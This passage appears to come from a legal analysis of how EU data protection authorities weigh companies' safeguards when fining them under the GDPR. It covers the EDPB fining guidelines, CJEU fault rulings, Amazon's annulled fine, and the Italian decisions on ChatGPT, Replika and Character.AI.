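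| Request | Who made it | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the "above and beyond" condition | DIGITALEUROPE | Kept |
| Credit a company's own repairs whether it made them before or after learning of an investigation | DIGITALEUROPE | Earlier repairs still more likely to count |
| Judge the timing of repairs from when the company became aware of the infringement | CIPL | Not adopted |
| Treat a strong data protection programme as a mitigating factor | CIPL | Not adopted |
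| Consider privacy-preserving techniques applied to the data | FEDMA | Technical protection still not necessarily mitigating |
| Lower the fine by default for members of a code, except after gross negligence | SRIW and SCOPE Europe | Credit still possible only "in some circumstances" |
| Take account of penalties already imposed by a code's monitoring body | CIPL, SRIW and SCOPE Europe | Authorities may do so but need not |

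The EDPB left the passages on points (c) and (d) unchanged in the final version. Paragraph 79 still cites the "above and beyond" rule as paragraph 82, its number in the draft, although the rule is now in paragraph 81.

After the consultation, the board did change other parts of the method, including the reductions for company size. The draft allowed authorities to halve the starting amount even for the largest companies, and gave the example of a supermarket chain with a turnover of €8 billion. The final version has no such reduction for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and the supermarket in the example now has a turnover of €450 million.

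### Does prevention go unrewarded?

DIGITALEUROPE called it excessive to ask companies to do more than the law requires. It also complained that the draft guidelines ignored the nature, purposes and size of the processing, which older guidelines had told authorities to consider. This was mistaken, because the draft quoted that passage from the older guidelines. DIGITALEUROPE proposed saying that compliance with Articles 25 and 32 could "exceptionally" be a mitigating circumstance, so most companies would have received no credit even under its wording.

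CIPL compared two organisations that commit similar infringements with similar effects, one with a stringent data protection programme and the other with none. It argued that the authority should take the first organisation's good faith into account. It also argued that if past infringements can raise a fine, a strong programme should be able to lower one.

The EDPB's answer is that "compliance with the GDPR is the norm", a phrase it uses when discussing a clean record. A discount for compulsory safeguards would reward companies for obeying the law, and nearly every company could claim it by pointing to its policies. The infringement would also show that those policies had failed where they were needed.

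The common method does distinguish between CIPL's two organisations, by raising the fine for the careless one. If both start at €1.8 million, like the AI company in the earlier worked example, the careful company's fine stays there because the method treats its safeguards as neutral. The careless company's fine rises by 20 percent, to €2.16 million, because its managers ignored warnings from their own engineers. The careful company pays €360,000 less, although its safeguards did not reduce its own fine.

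This does not help a company whose safeguards are much better than average. A third company whose safeguards just met the legal standard in every area but one would also be fined €1.8 million. The excellent company would pay the same amount unless the authority decided that it had gone above and beyond. On this narrower point, the industry bodies are right that extra prevention can go unrewarded.

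The GDPR's wording also gives some support to crediting compulsory measures. Article 83(2)(d) refers to measures that companies take "pursuant to Articles 25 and 32", which are compulsory. Under Recital 150, authorities should also consider measures to ensure compliance when they set a fine. Neither text guarantees a reduction, and an authority that treats such measures as neutral has still considered them. But because Article 83(2)(d) refers to compulsory measures, it is odd to read it as giving credit only for voluntary ones.

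The EDPB also applies its principle less strictly to repairs. A company has to limit the effects of a breach as well as prevent it, but limiting them can reduce the fine. The reason is probably practical. After an infringement, people may still be at risk, and a company that expects a fine anyway might prefer to keep quiet. A possible reduction gives it a reason to act quickly. Some laws go further and set discounts for safeguards in advance, which the EDPB's method does not allow.

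CIPL also objected to the current rule on timing, arguing that it favours deliberate infringers, who know what they are doing and can stop before an investigation, over negligent ones, who may not know that anything is wrong. But authorities already treat intent as making an infringement more serious, which offsets this advantage. Counting the time from when a company becomes aware of an infringement would also weaken its reason to look for problems. A company that never checked its AI system could wait for the authority's letter and then claim full credit for a prompt repair.

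The authorities' case is therefore stronger on timing and general compliance programmes than on safeguards that clearly exceed the usual standard. The exception in paragraph 81 could cover those safeguards, but a company can't plan around it without knowing what qualifies. One worked example of such a safeguard would have answered much of the objection, but the EDPB's section on responsibility had none in either the draft or the final version.

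## Whether good safeguards can rule out a fine

Safeguards seldom reduce a fine, but they might prevent one. An authority can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, and a company with strong safeguards can argue that its infringement was neither. That argument is most likely to succeed when the company could not have foreseen the failure. It rarely helps a company that knew what it was doing but misread the law. Having safeguards may even count against a company that ignored them.

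### No fine without fault

Article 83 GDPR does not expressly require fault for a fine. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in two judgments on 5 December 2023, one about a German landlord and one about a Lithuanian health agency.

The CJEU's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) concerned a property group with about 163,000 homes. In June 2017, the Berlin data protection authority found that the group kept tenants' records in an electronic archive, and could not tell whether the group needed them or had a way to ensure that it erased old ones. The authority asked the group to erase the records by the end of the year. Deutsche Wohnen replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons, and later said it would bring in a new system. By March 2019 it had shut down the old archive but had not yet moved the data. The authority fined it €14.385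 million for an intentional infringement and imposed 15 smaller fines over individual tenants.

A Berlin court threw out the fine because it read German law as requiring the authority to show first that a director or other representative had committed the offence. The CJEU rejected that requirement. It held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. The authority does not have to identify that person or show that management acted or knew about the infringement.

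But the CJEU required fault. The German, Estonian and Norwegian governments and the Council of the EU had argued that each country could decide whether to allow fines without it. The court replied that Article 83(2) lists intent and negligence among the factors to consider, and that none of them supports fining a blameless company. It added that differing national rules could distort competition between companies.

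Under the CJEU's test, a company is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR. A company therefore cannot avoid a fine just by showing that nobody there had thought about data protection.

The law firm Heuking (2023) noted that the CJEU did not explain how to establish a company's own intent or negligence separately from that of an individual. This could matter in a large AI company where an engineer knows that a chatbot stores users' medical details and a lawyer knows that the privacy notice promises not to, but neither knows both facts. The judgment does not settle whether an authority may combine their knowledge, though it would be odd if a company could avoid a fine by keeping its departments from talking to each other.

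### Fines for a contractor's conduct

In the Lithuanian case, the country's public health centre chose a company in spring 2020 to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19, and the centre's staff helped draft the questions. The app collected data from 3,802 people in about seven weeks. The centre never signed a contract, never acquired the app and did not authorise its release in the app stores. The Lithuanian authority still fined the centre €12,000, partly for infringing the rules on security and impact assessments, and fined the developer €3,000.

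The CJEU repeated the rule on fault and held that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf. The controller is not liable if the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the agreed arrangements, or acted in a way the controller cannot reasonably have consented to. The centre would also have avoided responsibility for the public release if it had expressly objected beforehand. It did not ask the developer to stop mentioning it in the app until about six weeks after the release.

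For a company that buys its AI system, clear instructions to the supplier are among the few safeguards that can remove liability altogether. If a bank's contract forbids its chatbot supplier to train models on customers' conversations, and the supplier secretly does so anyway, the supplier becomes the controller for that training. But if the bank knew about the training and let it continue, it would have trouble arguing that it had not consented.

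### Strong measures and an unforeseeable failure

In a security case, a company with good safeguards may not need to argue about fault. Under the Bulgarian tax agency ruling, measures can be appropriate even if hackers get past them. If they were appropriate, the company has not infringed Article 32 and cannot be fined under it.

Fault matters more where a rule requires a particular result, as the GDPR does when it requires personal data to be accurate. If a chatbot falsely tells users that a named teacher has a criminal record, the company may have infringed that principle however thoroughly it tested the model. It could then argue that it was not negligent, since the EDPB describes an unintentional infringement as one in which the company breached its legal duty of care.

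However, AI companies already know that chatbots invent facts about people. A company could have predicted that its chatbot would produce something like the sentence about the teacher, even if it could not have predicted that exact sentence. To escape a fine, it would probably have to show what it did about the known risk, such as filtering claims about criminal records and correcting errors quickly. OpenAI argued in Italy that it had not expected ChatGPT's success, which is a claim to have been surprised by events rather than by the law.

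A previously unknown software flaw is a better defence. Suppose attackers use such a flaw in a common database program to copy a company's chat logs on 1 May, and the supplier publishes a fix on 10 May. If the company had encrypted the logs and restricted access to them, it could credibly say that it was not negligent. The EDPB lists late updates as a sign of negligence, so a company that still had not installed the fix when attackers reached its logs in August could not credibly make that claim.

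The defence that good safeguards rule out a fine follows from the rule that a fine requires negligence, but its limits are uncertain. Neither judgment of December 2023 concerned a careful company with an unforeseeable failure. Deutsche Wohnen had received a warning more than two years before its fine, and the Lithuanian centre had helped to shape the app. The test in those judgments comes from competition law, where companies that fix prices know the facts of what they are doing, whereas a company with a hidden fault in its AI system may not.

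An organization with strong safeguards overall can still be fined if it lacks an obvious one. The hospital in the EDPB's example was only slightly negligent, but even slight negligence permits a fine.

### Why misreading the law rarely works

The CJEU took its test from a 2013 judgment about Austrian freight forwarders. Schenker and 30 other companies belonged to a group whose members had coordinated their tariffs. They relied on a law firm's advice and a decision by the national competition authority, but according to the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-681/11* (2013), neither protected them from a fine. They knew they were coordinating prices, and their mistaken view of the law made no difference as long as they could not have been unaware that the coordination restricted competition.

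The Advocate General, who advises the court, had thought that an excusable mistake about the law could be a defence, according to Solicitors Journal's *Ignorance is bliss*. On the article's reading, the judgment rules out that defence even for an honest and reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful.

Most disputes about training data are about how the law applies. A developer that trains a model on customers' emails knows that it is using them. If it believes that "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's legal grounds, allow this and a court later disagrees, it was mistaken only about the law. A careful legal memorandum would not normally protect it from a fine.

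This is harsh on companies that ask for advice and follow it. But if advice gave immunity, companies would have a reason to look for the lawyer with the most permissive opinion, and the people whose data they used would suffer the consequences. Under the test, a company might still plausibly argue that it could have been unaware it was breaking a rule if the rule is new and neither courts nor authorities have explained it. Amazon's case may show when this argument can succeed.

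### Amazon's annulled fine

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its profiling of users for targeted advertising. The country's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026 and sent the case back. According to the CJEU's *Aperçu des mois de février et mars 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, the court relied on the two judgments of December 2023, which required the CNPD to examine negligence. Those judgments governed the case even though the CNPD had reached its decision more than two years before them, because the CJEU's interpretation applies from the date the GDPR took effect.

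The court upheld most of the findings against Amazon. It agreed that the company's legitimate interests did not justify the profiling and that it had not informed users adequately. It rejected a finding about the right to object, because of the scope of the investigation and Amazon's rights of defence. The CNPD (2026) said that the court had endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety", which fairly describes the ruling on the infringements but not on the fine.

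PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The CNPD accepted in 2021 that the infringements were not intentional and that Amazon had analysed its duties in good faith. It treated this as a reason to reduce the fine but never asked whether Amazon had been negligent, which it admitted at a hearing in January 2026. The judges declined to assess negligence themselves because Amazon was entitled to have the authority decide the question first and a court then review the decision.

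The CNPD must now decide whether Amazon was at least negligent in each confirmed infringement, judged by the law and practice of the time. Amazon told the news site Paperjam (2026) that it had worked in good faith under "an ambiguous new privacy law" with no clear guidance. Good faith excludes intent but not negligence under the CJEU's test. The ambiguity argument is stronger for the legal basis, which required weighing competing interests, than for the privacy notices, whose required contents the GDPR lists.

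### When an authority should not fine at all

The Luxembourg court also found that the CNPD had wrongly treated a fine as the almost automatic result of an infringement, without considering whether a reprimand or an order would have been enough. This gives companies another way to avoid a fine. Unlike the argument about negligence, it is available even to companies that were at fault.

In the leading case, decided in 2024, an employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her and obtained her written assurance that she had not copied the data or passed them on (SCL, *CJEU rules that a supervisory authority is not required to exercise*, 2024). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-768/21* (2024) held that an authority may refrain from imposing a fine where the company has already taken the necessary measures on its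 own initiative.

An AI company could rely on this ruling if, for instance, one support worker read a user's conversations out of curiosity and the company caught it, disciplined the worker and closed the gap. The ruling would help less if the whole staff had had the same access for a year. It allows the authority to decide against a fine but gives the company no right to that outcome. After the Amazon judgment, an authority that never considers deciding against a fine risks having a court overturn the one it imposes.

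### When internal warnings count against a company

Safeguards can also produce evidence that an infringement was intentional. Under Example 4 of the EDPB guidelines, an infringement may be intentional if top management explicitly authorised it, or if the company went ahead despite advice from its data protection officer or in disregard of its own policies. In the guidelines' phone company example, the authority considered the infringement intentional because the company acted against its officer's advice.

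If an ignored warning moved the infringement in the earlier worked example from medium to high, the starting amount of €1.8 million would rise by at least €600,000 before the authority considered any other factor.

The EDPB treats failure to adopt a policy as a sign of negligence, but disregard for an existing policy as a possible sign of intent. A company that bans staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot, and then lets its sales team do so, could therefore look worse than a competitor that never wrote a rule. However, the EDPB also lists failure to read and follow a policy under negligence, so the classification depends largely on whether someone knowingly ignored the rule.

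Companies might respond by writing less down. Suppose testers find 40 weaknesses in a chatbot before launch. The company fixes 35, and one of the other five later exposes users' conversations. The test report now proves that the company knew. A competitor that did no testing has no such document, and its managers may decide that this is safer. Other companies might ask testers to soften their language, or route the work through lawyers to try to keep it confidential.

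The usual reply is that a company that knowingly exposes people to a danger deserves a larger fine than one that overlooked it. That seems right, but ignorance also offers little protection in practice. Authorities can find negligence without proving that a company knew of the danger. Skipping an impact assessment before a high-risk use is itself an infringement, and a company without test records will struggle to show that its security was appropriate. The competitor in the example has probably broken more rules than the company that tested.

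The reply works less well for the five unfixed weaknesses. Honest testing of an AI system always leaves some weaknesses unfixed, and postponing a minor repair is different from ignoring a warning. The company would be in a much better position if it had recorded why it ranked those five last, what it did to limit the risk in the meantime and when it planned to fix them. An authority could then treat the report as evidence of care. But neither of the EDPB's examples involves a company that took a warning seriously but had not finished acting on it, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against putting too much in writing.

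## Chatbots: the Italian decisions on ChatGPT and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024. The Garante followed the EDPB's common method and named the missing safeguards that counted against the company and the fixes that counted in its favour. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the Garante was not the right authority to impose it. The judge did not examine the reasoning about safeguards. That reasoning therefore has no legal force, but it still shows how an authority approaches a chatbot.

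### From a bug to five infringements

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying users. Garante Privacy opened an inquiry after press reports and soon widened it to the training of the model and the protection of children, according to its decision on the fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

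On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the order on 11 April, subject to nine conditions. Among other things, OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models, let people object to the use of their data, and ask all users in Italy for their age. It also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, and agree on the content with the Garante first.

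OpenAI reported at the end of April that it had met the first seven conditions. By the 15 May deadline for the campaign, the company had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two national papers and put up a web page, all without the Garante's agreement. It later offered radio and television messages, but the Garante judged the plans inadequate.

The formal charges followed in January 2024. In the final decision, the Garante found that OpenAI had

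- failed to report the March breach to the Italian authority;
- failed to show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT;
- given users and non-users too little information;
- launched without any age checks;
- disobeyed the order to run the campaign.

The Garante had also charged OpenAI with inaccuracy, because ChatGPT made false statements about people. This charge was the closest to what most people would call an AI harm, but it did not lead to a fine. The Garante considered the infringement still under way when OpenAI acquired a European base in Ireland in February 2024, so it passed the file to the Irish Data Protection Commission. OpenAI had described its safeguards against false answers at length, including an on-screen warning, a way to request corrections and a filter that could block a person's details. The Garante acknowledged these safeguards as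 a work in progress and did not decide whether they were enough.

### Documents dated too late

OpenAI said that its legal basis for training its models was "legitimate interests". The Garante left it to the Irish authority to decide whether this basis was adequate. It found a narrower infringement, which was that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

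The first draft of OpenAI's impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. Its legitimate interests assessment was undated, but OpenAI later told the Garante that it had finished the first draft on the same day. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once people in Europe began using it as a service. The Garante held that the GDPR applied from the day of release.

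A dated assessment from October 2022 would probably have answered this charge even if its reasoning had been weak, because the Garante did not judge the reasoning. Writing down a decision before acting on it also takes less work than most safeguards.

The Garante was just as strict about informing people. In March 2023 the privacy policy existed only in English, and the link to it appeared too late in sign-up for people to read it before entering their details. The policy contained nothing for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and articles it had published since 2016. The Garante replied that ordinary people had no reason to look for them.

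### The missing age check

ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Until the Garante stepped in, OpenAI did not ask new users their age. It only provided an email address for reporting children under 13.

OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, and that ChatGPT was not aimed at children. It also said it had already removed sexual and illegal material from the training data, asked outside experts to attack the model before release, and built filters to block harmful answers for all users.

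The Garante accepted that Europe had no agreed standard for age checks, but held that a company must still make a reasonable effort with the technology available. It tied this duty to OpenAI's legal basis, which was its contract with each user to provide the service. Under EDPB guidance, a company that relies on a contract must be able to show that the contract is valid, and OpenAI could not show this for a 14-year-old whose parents knew nothing about it. The Garante dropped a separate charge about children's consent because OpenAI had not relied on consent.

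OpenAI had also said that it protected conversations before using them for training by separating them from users' accounts, filtering out identifying details and having people check the result. The Garante called users' right to object irrelevant to the age checks because it concerned a later stage of the processing, and gave the other steps no weight on this charge either. The outcome was the same in the EDPB's hospital example.

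The content filters are a harder case because they addressed the risk the Garante had named, that children would receive unsuitable answers. An 11-year-old who signs up unnoticed is safer with a chatbot that refuses to write sexual content for anyone. Yet the Garante did not assess how well the filters worked or mention them when it set the fine. It could still have found an infringement, since filters do not tell a company whether a parent has agreed. But it should at least have considered them when it judged OpenAI's degree of responsibility.

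### Three fines in one

The Garante treated the failures on legal basis, information and age checks as a single course of conduct, subject to one legal maximum. It treated the unreported breach and the disobeyed order separately. The Garante used OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023, about €948.5 million, which makes the upper-tier maximum about €37.9 million and the lower-tier maximum about €19 million. The table compares each fine with the starting range under the EDPB's method.

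| Part of the fine | Seriousness | Legal maximum | EDPB starting range | Fine | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, information and age checks | High | €37.9 million | €7.6 million to €37.9 million | €9 million | 24% |
| Unreported breach | Low | €19.0 million | Up to €1.9 million | €320,000 | 1.7% |
| Disobeyed order | High | €37.9 million | €7.6 million to €37.9 million | €5.68 million | 15% |

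For the first part, the Garante cited the novelty of the technology and the number of people affected. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data could have included information about anyone in the country who appeared on the web. The infringements lasted only four months, but the Garante did not count this in OpenAI's favor because they ended only when it intervened.

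The share of the €9 million that relates to age checks cannot be separated out. If the missing checks had been the only infringement, the lower-tier maximum would have applied, and a high rating would have put the starting amount between €3.8 million and €19 million.

The fine for the breach punished OpenAI's failure to tell the Garante, and not the bug itself. OpenAI had reported the breach to the Irish authority within 72 hours, expecting it to inform the others. But it had no European base at the time, so it should have notified the authority of every country where users were affected. (The final order cites Article 32, on security, but the reasoning concerns only Article 33, on reporting breaches, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

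The Garante rated the infringement's seriousness as low partly because OpenAI had quickly suspended the service, fixed the bug and helped correct the open-source software that contained it. It considered the repair a step earlier than usual, where a repair can reduce the fine more. A medium rating would have meant a starting amount of at least €1.9 million, almost six times the eventual fine. However, the bug had affected at most 440 people in Italy and the data were of an ordinary kind, so the rating might have been low even after a slower repair.

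### One gap, four effects

The lack of safeguards at launch affected the €9 million fine in four ways. It infringed Articles 24 and 25. It also made the infringements more serious, because without age checks the data probably included information about children. The Garante called OpenAI's negligence gross because the company had launched a worldwide service without the minimum measures. Finally, the missing safeguards increased OpenAI's degree of responsibility, which the Garante treated as an aggravating factor.

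The finding about children's data goes beyond the infringement itself because it describes who was at risk. The findings of gross negligence and high responsibility are hard to tell apart. Both rest on OpenAI's release of ChatGPT without suitable measures, and the Garante gave no further fact, such as an ignored warning, to justify counting this twice.

The Garante also counted a financial benefit against OpenAI, reasoning that the infringements had given the company a competitive advantage. It did not estimate the benefit. OpenAI had told the Garante that it gained nothing from the infringements and that its revenue in Italy began only with the paid version, in February 2023.

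OpenAI denied any fault. It relied on the *Deutsche Wohnen* ruling and said it had been a small research organisation that did not foresee ChatGPT's success. The Garante applied the test from the same ruling and held that a company must comply before it starts processing data, not once its product becomes popular. It also held that OpenAI could not plead a lack of resources, although the company had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023.

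The Garante also used OpenAI's account of its own safeguards as proof of negligence. At a hearing in April 2024, the company had said that from the beginning it followed a privacy model based on transparency, data protection by design and a right to opt out. The Garante concluded from this that OpenAI knew what the law expected. A company has to describe its safeguards to get credit for them, but general claims like these can hurt its case more than they help when the specific safeguard at issue was missing.

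### What earned OpenAI credit

The Garante listed four mitigating measures by OpenAI. The company had updated its privacy notice to cover training, placed the notice where people could read it before signing up, added age gates for new and existing users, and limited the personal data it used in training.

The Garante credited these changes under point (f) of Article 83(2), which covers cooperation with the authority. That fits the timing, because OpenAI made most of them after the March 2023 order, too late to count as repairs on its own initiative. But the first three correspond closely to conditions the Garante had imposed, and the EDPB normally treats obeying an order as neutral. The Garante was therefore more generous to repairs than the EDPB's guidelines suggest, perhaps because OpenAI had acted within weeks.

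The credit for limiting personal data in training is more surprising. OpenAI had told the Garante that it excluded websites containing large amounts of personal information, and that some of its measures dated from the training of GPT-3, years before ChatGPT. Others came later, and the Garante did not say which it was crediting. If it included the older ones, this would be a rare case of an authority lowering a fine for a safeguard the company already had, although the Garante classed it as a repair.

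OpenAI also said its age checks went further than its competitors' did. In May 2023 it had proposed five methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and asked the Garante for its views. The Garante told the company to choose for itself. OpenAI hired the age-check company Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie, scan an identity document or check a payment card. Yoti would tell OpenAI only whether the person had passed. The Garante did not list Yoti separately among the mitigating measures, and it did not describe anything OpenAI had done as going beyond what the law required.

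### How large was the credit?

The decision gives no starting amounts and no figure for any factor, so nobody outside the Garante can tell how much the repairs reduced the fine. If the Garante started from the bottom of the high band, €7.6 million, the aggravating factors outweighed the repairs and raised the fine by €1.4 million to €9 million. If it started from 40 percent of the maximum, about €15.2 million, the repairs outweighed the aggravating factors and lowered the fine by more than €6 million to the same €9 million.

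The fine for disobeying the order is even harder to explain. At €5.68 million, it is a quarter below the lowest starting amount for a serious infringement. The EDPB's method permits this because mitigating factors and the final proportionality check are applied after the starting amount is set. But none of the four mitigating measures concerns the information campaign, and the Garante expressly refused to consider OpenAI's size or the short deadline.

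The three fines add up to exactly €15 million, which suggests that the Garante may have decided on a total it considered proportionate and then divided it up, with €5.68 million as the remainder. If so, the individual amounts are weak evidence of the value of any safeguard, and even a company with access to the whole file could not work out how much its privacy notice or age gate had reduced its fines.

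The campaign accounted for 38 percent of the total fine, nearly two thirds as much as the failures on legal basis, information and age checks combined. OpenAI said that it had no marketing department, little time and no experience of such campaigns. Agreeing a text with the Garante in advance would have cost little compared with the fine.

The only reduction with a stated size did not depend on safeguards. Under Italy's privacy code, OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within 60 days, whether or not it had fixed anything.

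### The annulment

OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision that had imposed it. According to Tribunale di Roma (2026), OpenAI had raised ten objections. The judge upheld the first and therefore did not examine the others, including those about the age checks and the size of the fine.

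The successful objection concerned the "one-stop shop", the rule that one lead authority handles a cross-border case. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act for its own territory. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its case by then but did not decide it until November.

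The Garante argued that the infringements it fined were complete before February 2024, and that only continuing infringements had to go to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up a European base before a final decision. The EDPB had written that the issue arose "mainly" with continuing infringements, but the judge read this as describing how often it arises, not as a limit. She added that the Garante's approach would make which authority may decide a case depend on the merits. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

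Garante Privacy has "temporarily" removed the decision from its website, which suggests it may not regard the matter as closed. Its notice refers to the judgment but not to an appeal.

The judgment therefore does not establish whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. It does not clear OpenAI of the infringements either, because the power to decide on them lies with the Irish authority. A new fine could be larger, because it would depend on OpenAI's more recent turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the same share of the maximum fine that produced €9 million would be about €95 million.

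### Replika's age checks

Luka, a San Francisco company, operates Replika, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante blocked the service in Italy on 2 February 2023, a few weeks before it acted against ChatGPT. In June it suspended the block on conditions that included age checks. The Garante announced a €5 million fine in *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025.

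Garante Privacy's decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), concerns the service as it stood on the day of the block. Luka said that Replika was only for adults, but the Garante found that people could sign up with a name, an email address and their gender, and that the chatbot kept talking to users who made it clear that they were children. Some of its answers were sexually explicit. To support its view of the risk, the Garante cited foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot.

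Luka, by contrast, told the Garante in May 2023 that its mobile app had refused users under 18 even before the block, that Apple's store listed the app for people aged 17 and over, and that only paying users could access adult content. But after the Garante brought formal charges in February 2024, Luka sent no defence and did not ask for a hearing. The Garante concluded that there had been no age checks.

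Because Replika was for adults only, Luka had no reason to hold the data of children who signed up. The Garante therefore treated the missing age checks as a breach of the duty to collect no more data than necessary, as well as of Articles 24 and 25. OpenAI's infringement differed because ChatGPT accepted teenagers with a parent's permission, which OpenAI had failed to check.

Luka also submitted an undated, unsigned impact assessment. The Garante found nothing in it to show that the company had chosen a legal basis for developing its model before the block. Without a date, the assessment was evidence only that it existed when Luka submitted it, three months after the Garante had intervened. Luka may have written a good assessment before launch, but it bore the consequences because it could not show that it had.

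Luka introduced age checks after the block, and in July 2023 it reported that it had met all the conditions. When the Garante tested the system before its 2025 decision, it found that users could get around the checks both when signing up and afterwards. Software meant to detect from conversations that a user might be a child reacted only to the most explicit statements. The Garante welcomed the fact that users could now report inappropriate answers, but it could not establish what happened to their reports.

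The tests checked whether the safeguards worked in practice, which is what the law emphasizes. Luka had, at least in name, each type of safeguard it had promised, and a company that relied on a list of its features would have thought itself compliant. A tester could probably have found the weaknesses in an afternoon. The Garante ordered Luka to correct them within thirty days. It made no such order about the legal basis, because Luka had since explained it properly in its privacy policy.

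It is still unknown whether any of these repairs reduced the fine. As of May 2026, the published decision still left out the explanation of the amount, which the Garante has withheld while Luka's appeal is pending.

The EDPB's table of reductions for smaller companies gives a rough idea of how the Garante may have reached Luka's €5 million fine. The highest starting amount for one upper-tier infringement is €4 million for a company with a turnover below €100 million, and €2 million if the turnover is below €50 million. Either Luka's turnover was at least €100 million, or the Garante skipped the reduction, added several fines together, or raised the amount for aggravating factors. In any of these cases, the Garante is unlikely to have reduced the fine much for Luka's repairs unless it started from a very high figure.

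Luka cannot easily use the defence that worked for OpenAI. It told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, but it did not name the company or provide any documents, and its privacy policy and terms did not mention any such establishment. The Garante therefore considered itself competent. The Garante has opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model, including its risk assessments and data protection measures.

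### A much smaller fine for Character.AI

In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind Character.AI, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report, the company informed users poorly, completed its impact assessment late, and had weaknesses in its age checks and its protection of minors. Like Replika, Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, but it also accepts minors.

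Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante acknowledged some corrections the company had made during the investigation, but still ordered it to improve its age checks, stop children from immediately trying again after a refusal, and make minors' accounts private by default.

Character.AI's fine is about a thirtieth of Luka's. Part of the reason may be that Character.AI had some checks and an impact assessment, even if they were weak or late, while Luka had no checks and could not date its assessment. But a difference in turnover, or in the number of Italian users, could by itself account for a gap of this size.

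The Italian cases make it fairly clear that neither a minimum age in the terms of service nor an app store rating counts as an age check. The Garante gave OpenAI some credit for adding a gate that asks for a date of birth as a first fix, but in Replika's case it expected such a gate to stop a child who lies. It has not said how reliable a check must be. Yoti's selfie method, for example, had an average error of 1.79 years, so it would often mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old.

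Stricter age checks also require more data from everyone, including adults, and the GDPR otherwise discourages collecting more data. OpenAI's arrangement with Yoti reduced this problem because OpenAI never saw the selfie or the identity document. A company that chooses such a system, records its reasons and tests whether children can get past it would be in a much stronger position than OpenAI or Luka was in early 2023, though it still could not be sure that the Garante would consider the system sufficient.

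### Why a Belgian chatbot company got an order

The Belgian authority, the Autorité de protection des données, took a milder approach to an app that lets users create their own chatbots. Complainants had objected to the company's use of their conversations to train its models. The authority's notice of 17 November 2026, *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, does not name the company.

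Safeguards helped this company twice. First, the authority found that legitimate interests allowed the company to train on ordinary conversations, partly because users could expect this use and partly because the company had several protections for their rights. The safeguards therefore helped the company avoid an infringement, which benefits it more than any reduction in a fine.

Training on sensitive conversations, such as those about health, religion or sexual orientation, required explicit consent, however carefully the company handled the data. The company did not have that consent, and it had also told users too little about the training.

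Because the company had already taken measures, the authority chose to issue a reprimand and an order to comply within four months. It explained that an order would let the company continue these efforts. During the proceedings, for instance, the company had updated its privacy policy on ordinary conversations. The German savings bank ruling allows authorities to make such a choice.

OpenAI also made changes during the proceedings but was fined anyway. The Belgian company was in a stronger position, since the authority accepted much of its training as lawful and it had not disobeyed an earlier order. But part of the difference in outcome probably comes from the authorities themselves. The Belgian notice gives no indication of how many measures a company needs to take, or how early, to avoid a fine.

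If the company misses the order's deadline, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two infringements. A 90-day delay would cost it €180,000, more than the Italian fine on Character.AI.

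## Automated decisions: what human review is worth

The GDPR treats access to a human reviewer as a safeguard when software decides who gets a credit card or a delivery shift. Authorities have fined several companies because that review was missing or meant little in practice. None of the decisions below lowered a fine because a company already had a reviewer. Authorities gave credit only for changes that companies made after the investigation began.

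### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this bans such decisions unless they are necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), a company that relies on a contract or on consent must also protect people's rights, at least by letting them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require it to tell people about the automation and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

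Human involvement therefore has two legal effects, depending on when it happens. If a loan officer really decides each application and the software only helps, Article 22 does not apply. If the software decides alone, the bank needs one of the exceptions, and an officer must be available to applicants who object. A bank that automates under the contract exception and offers no such officer breaks a rule that is subject to the upper tier of fines.

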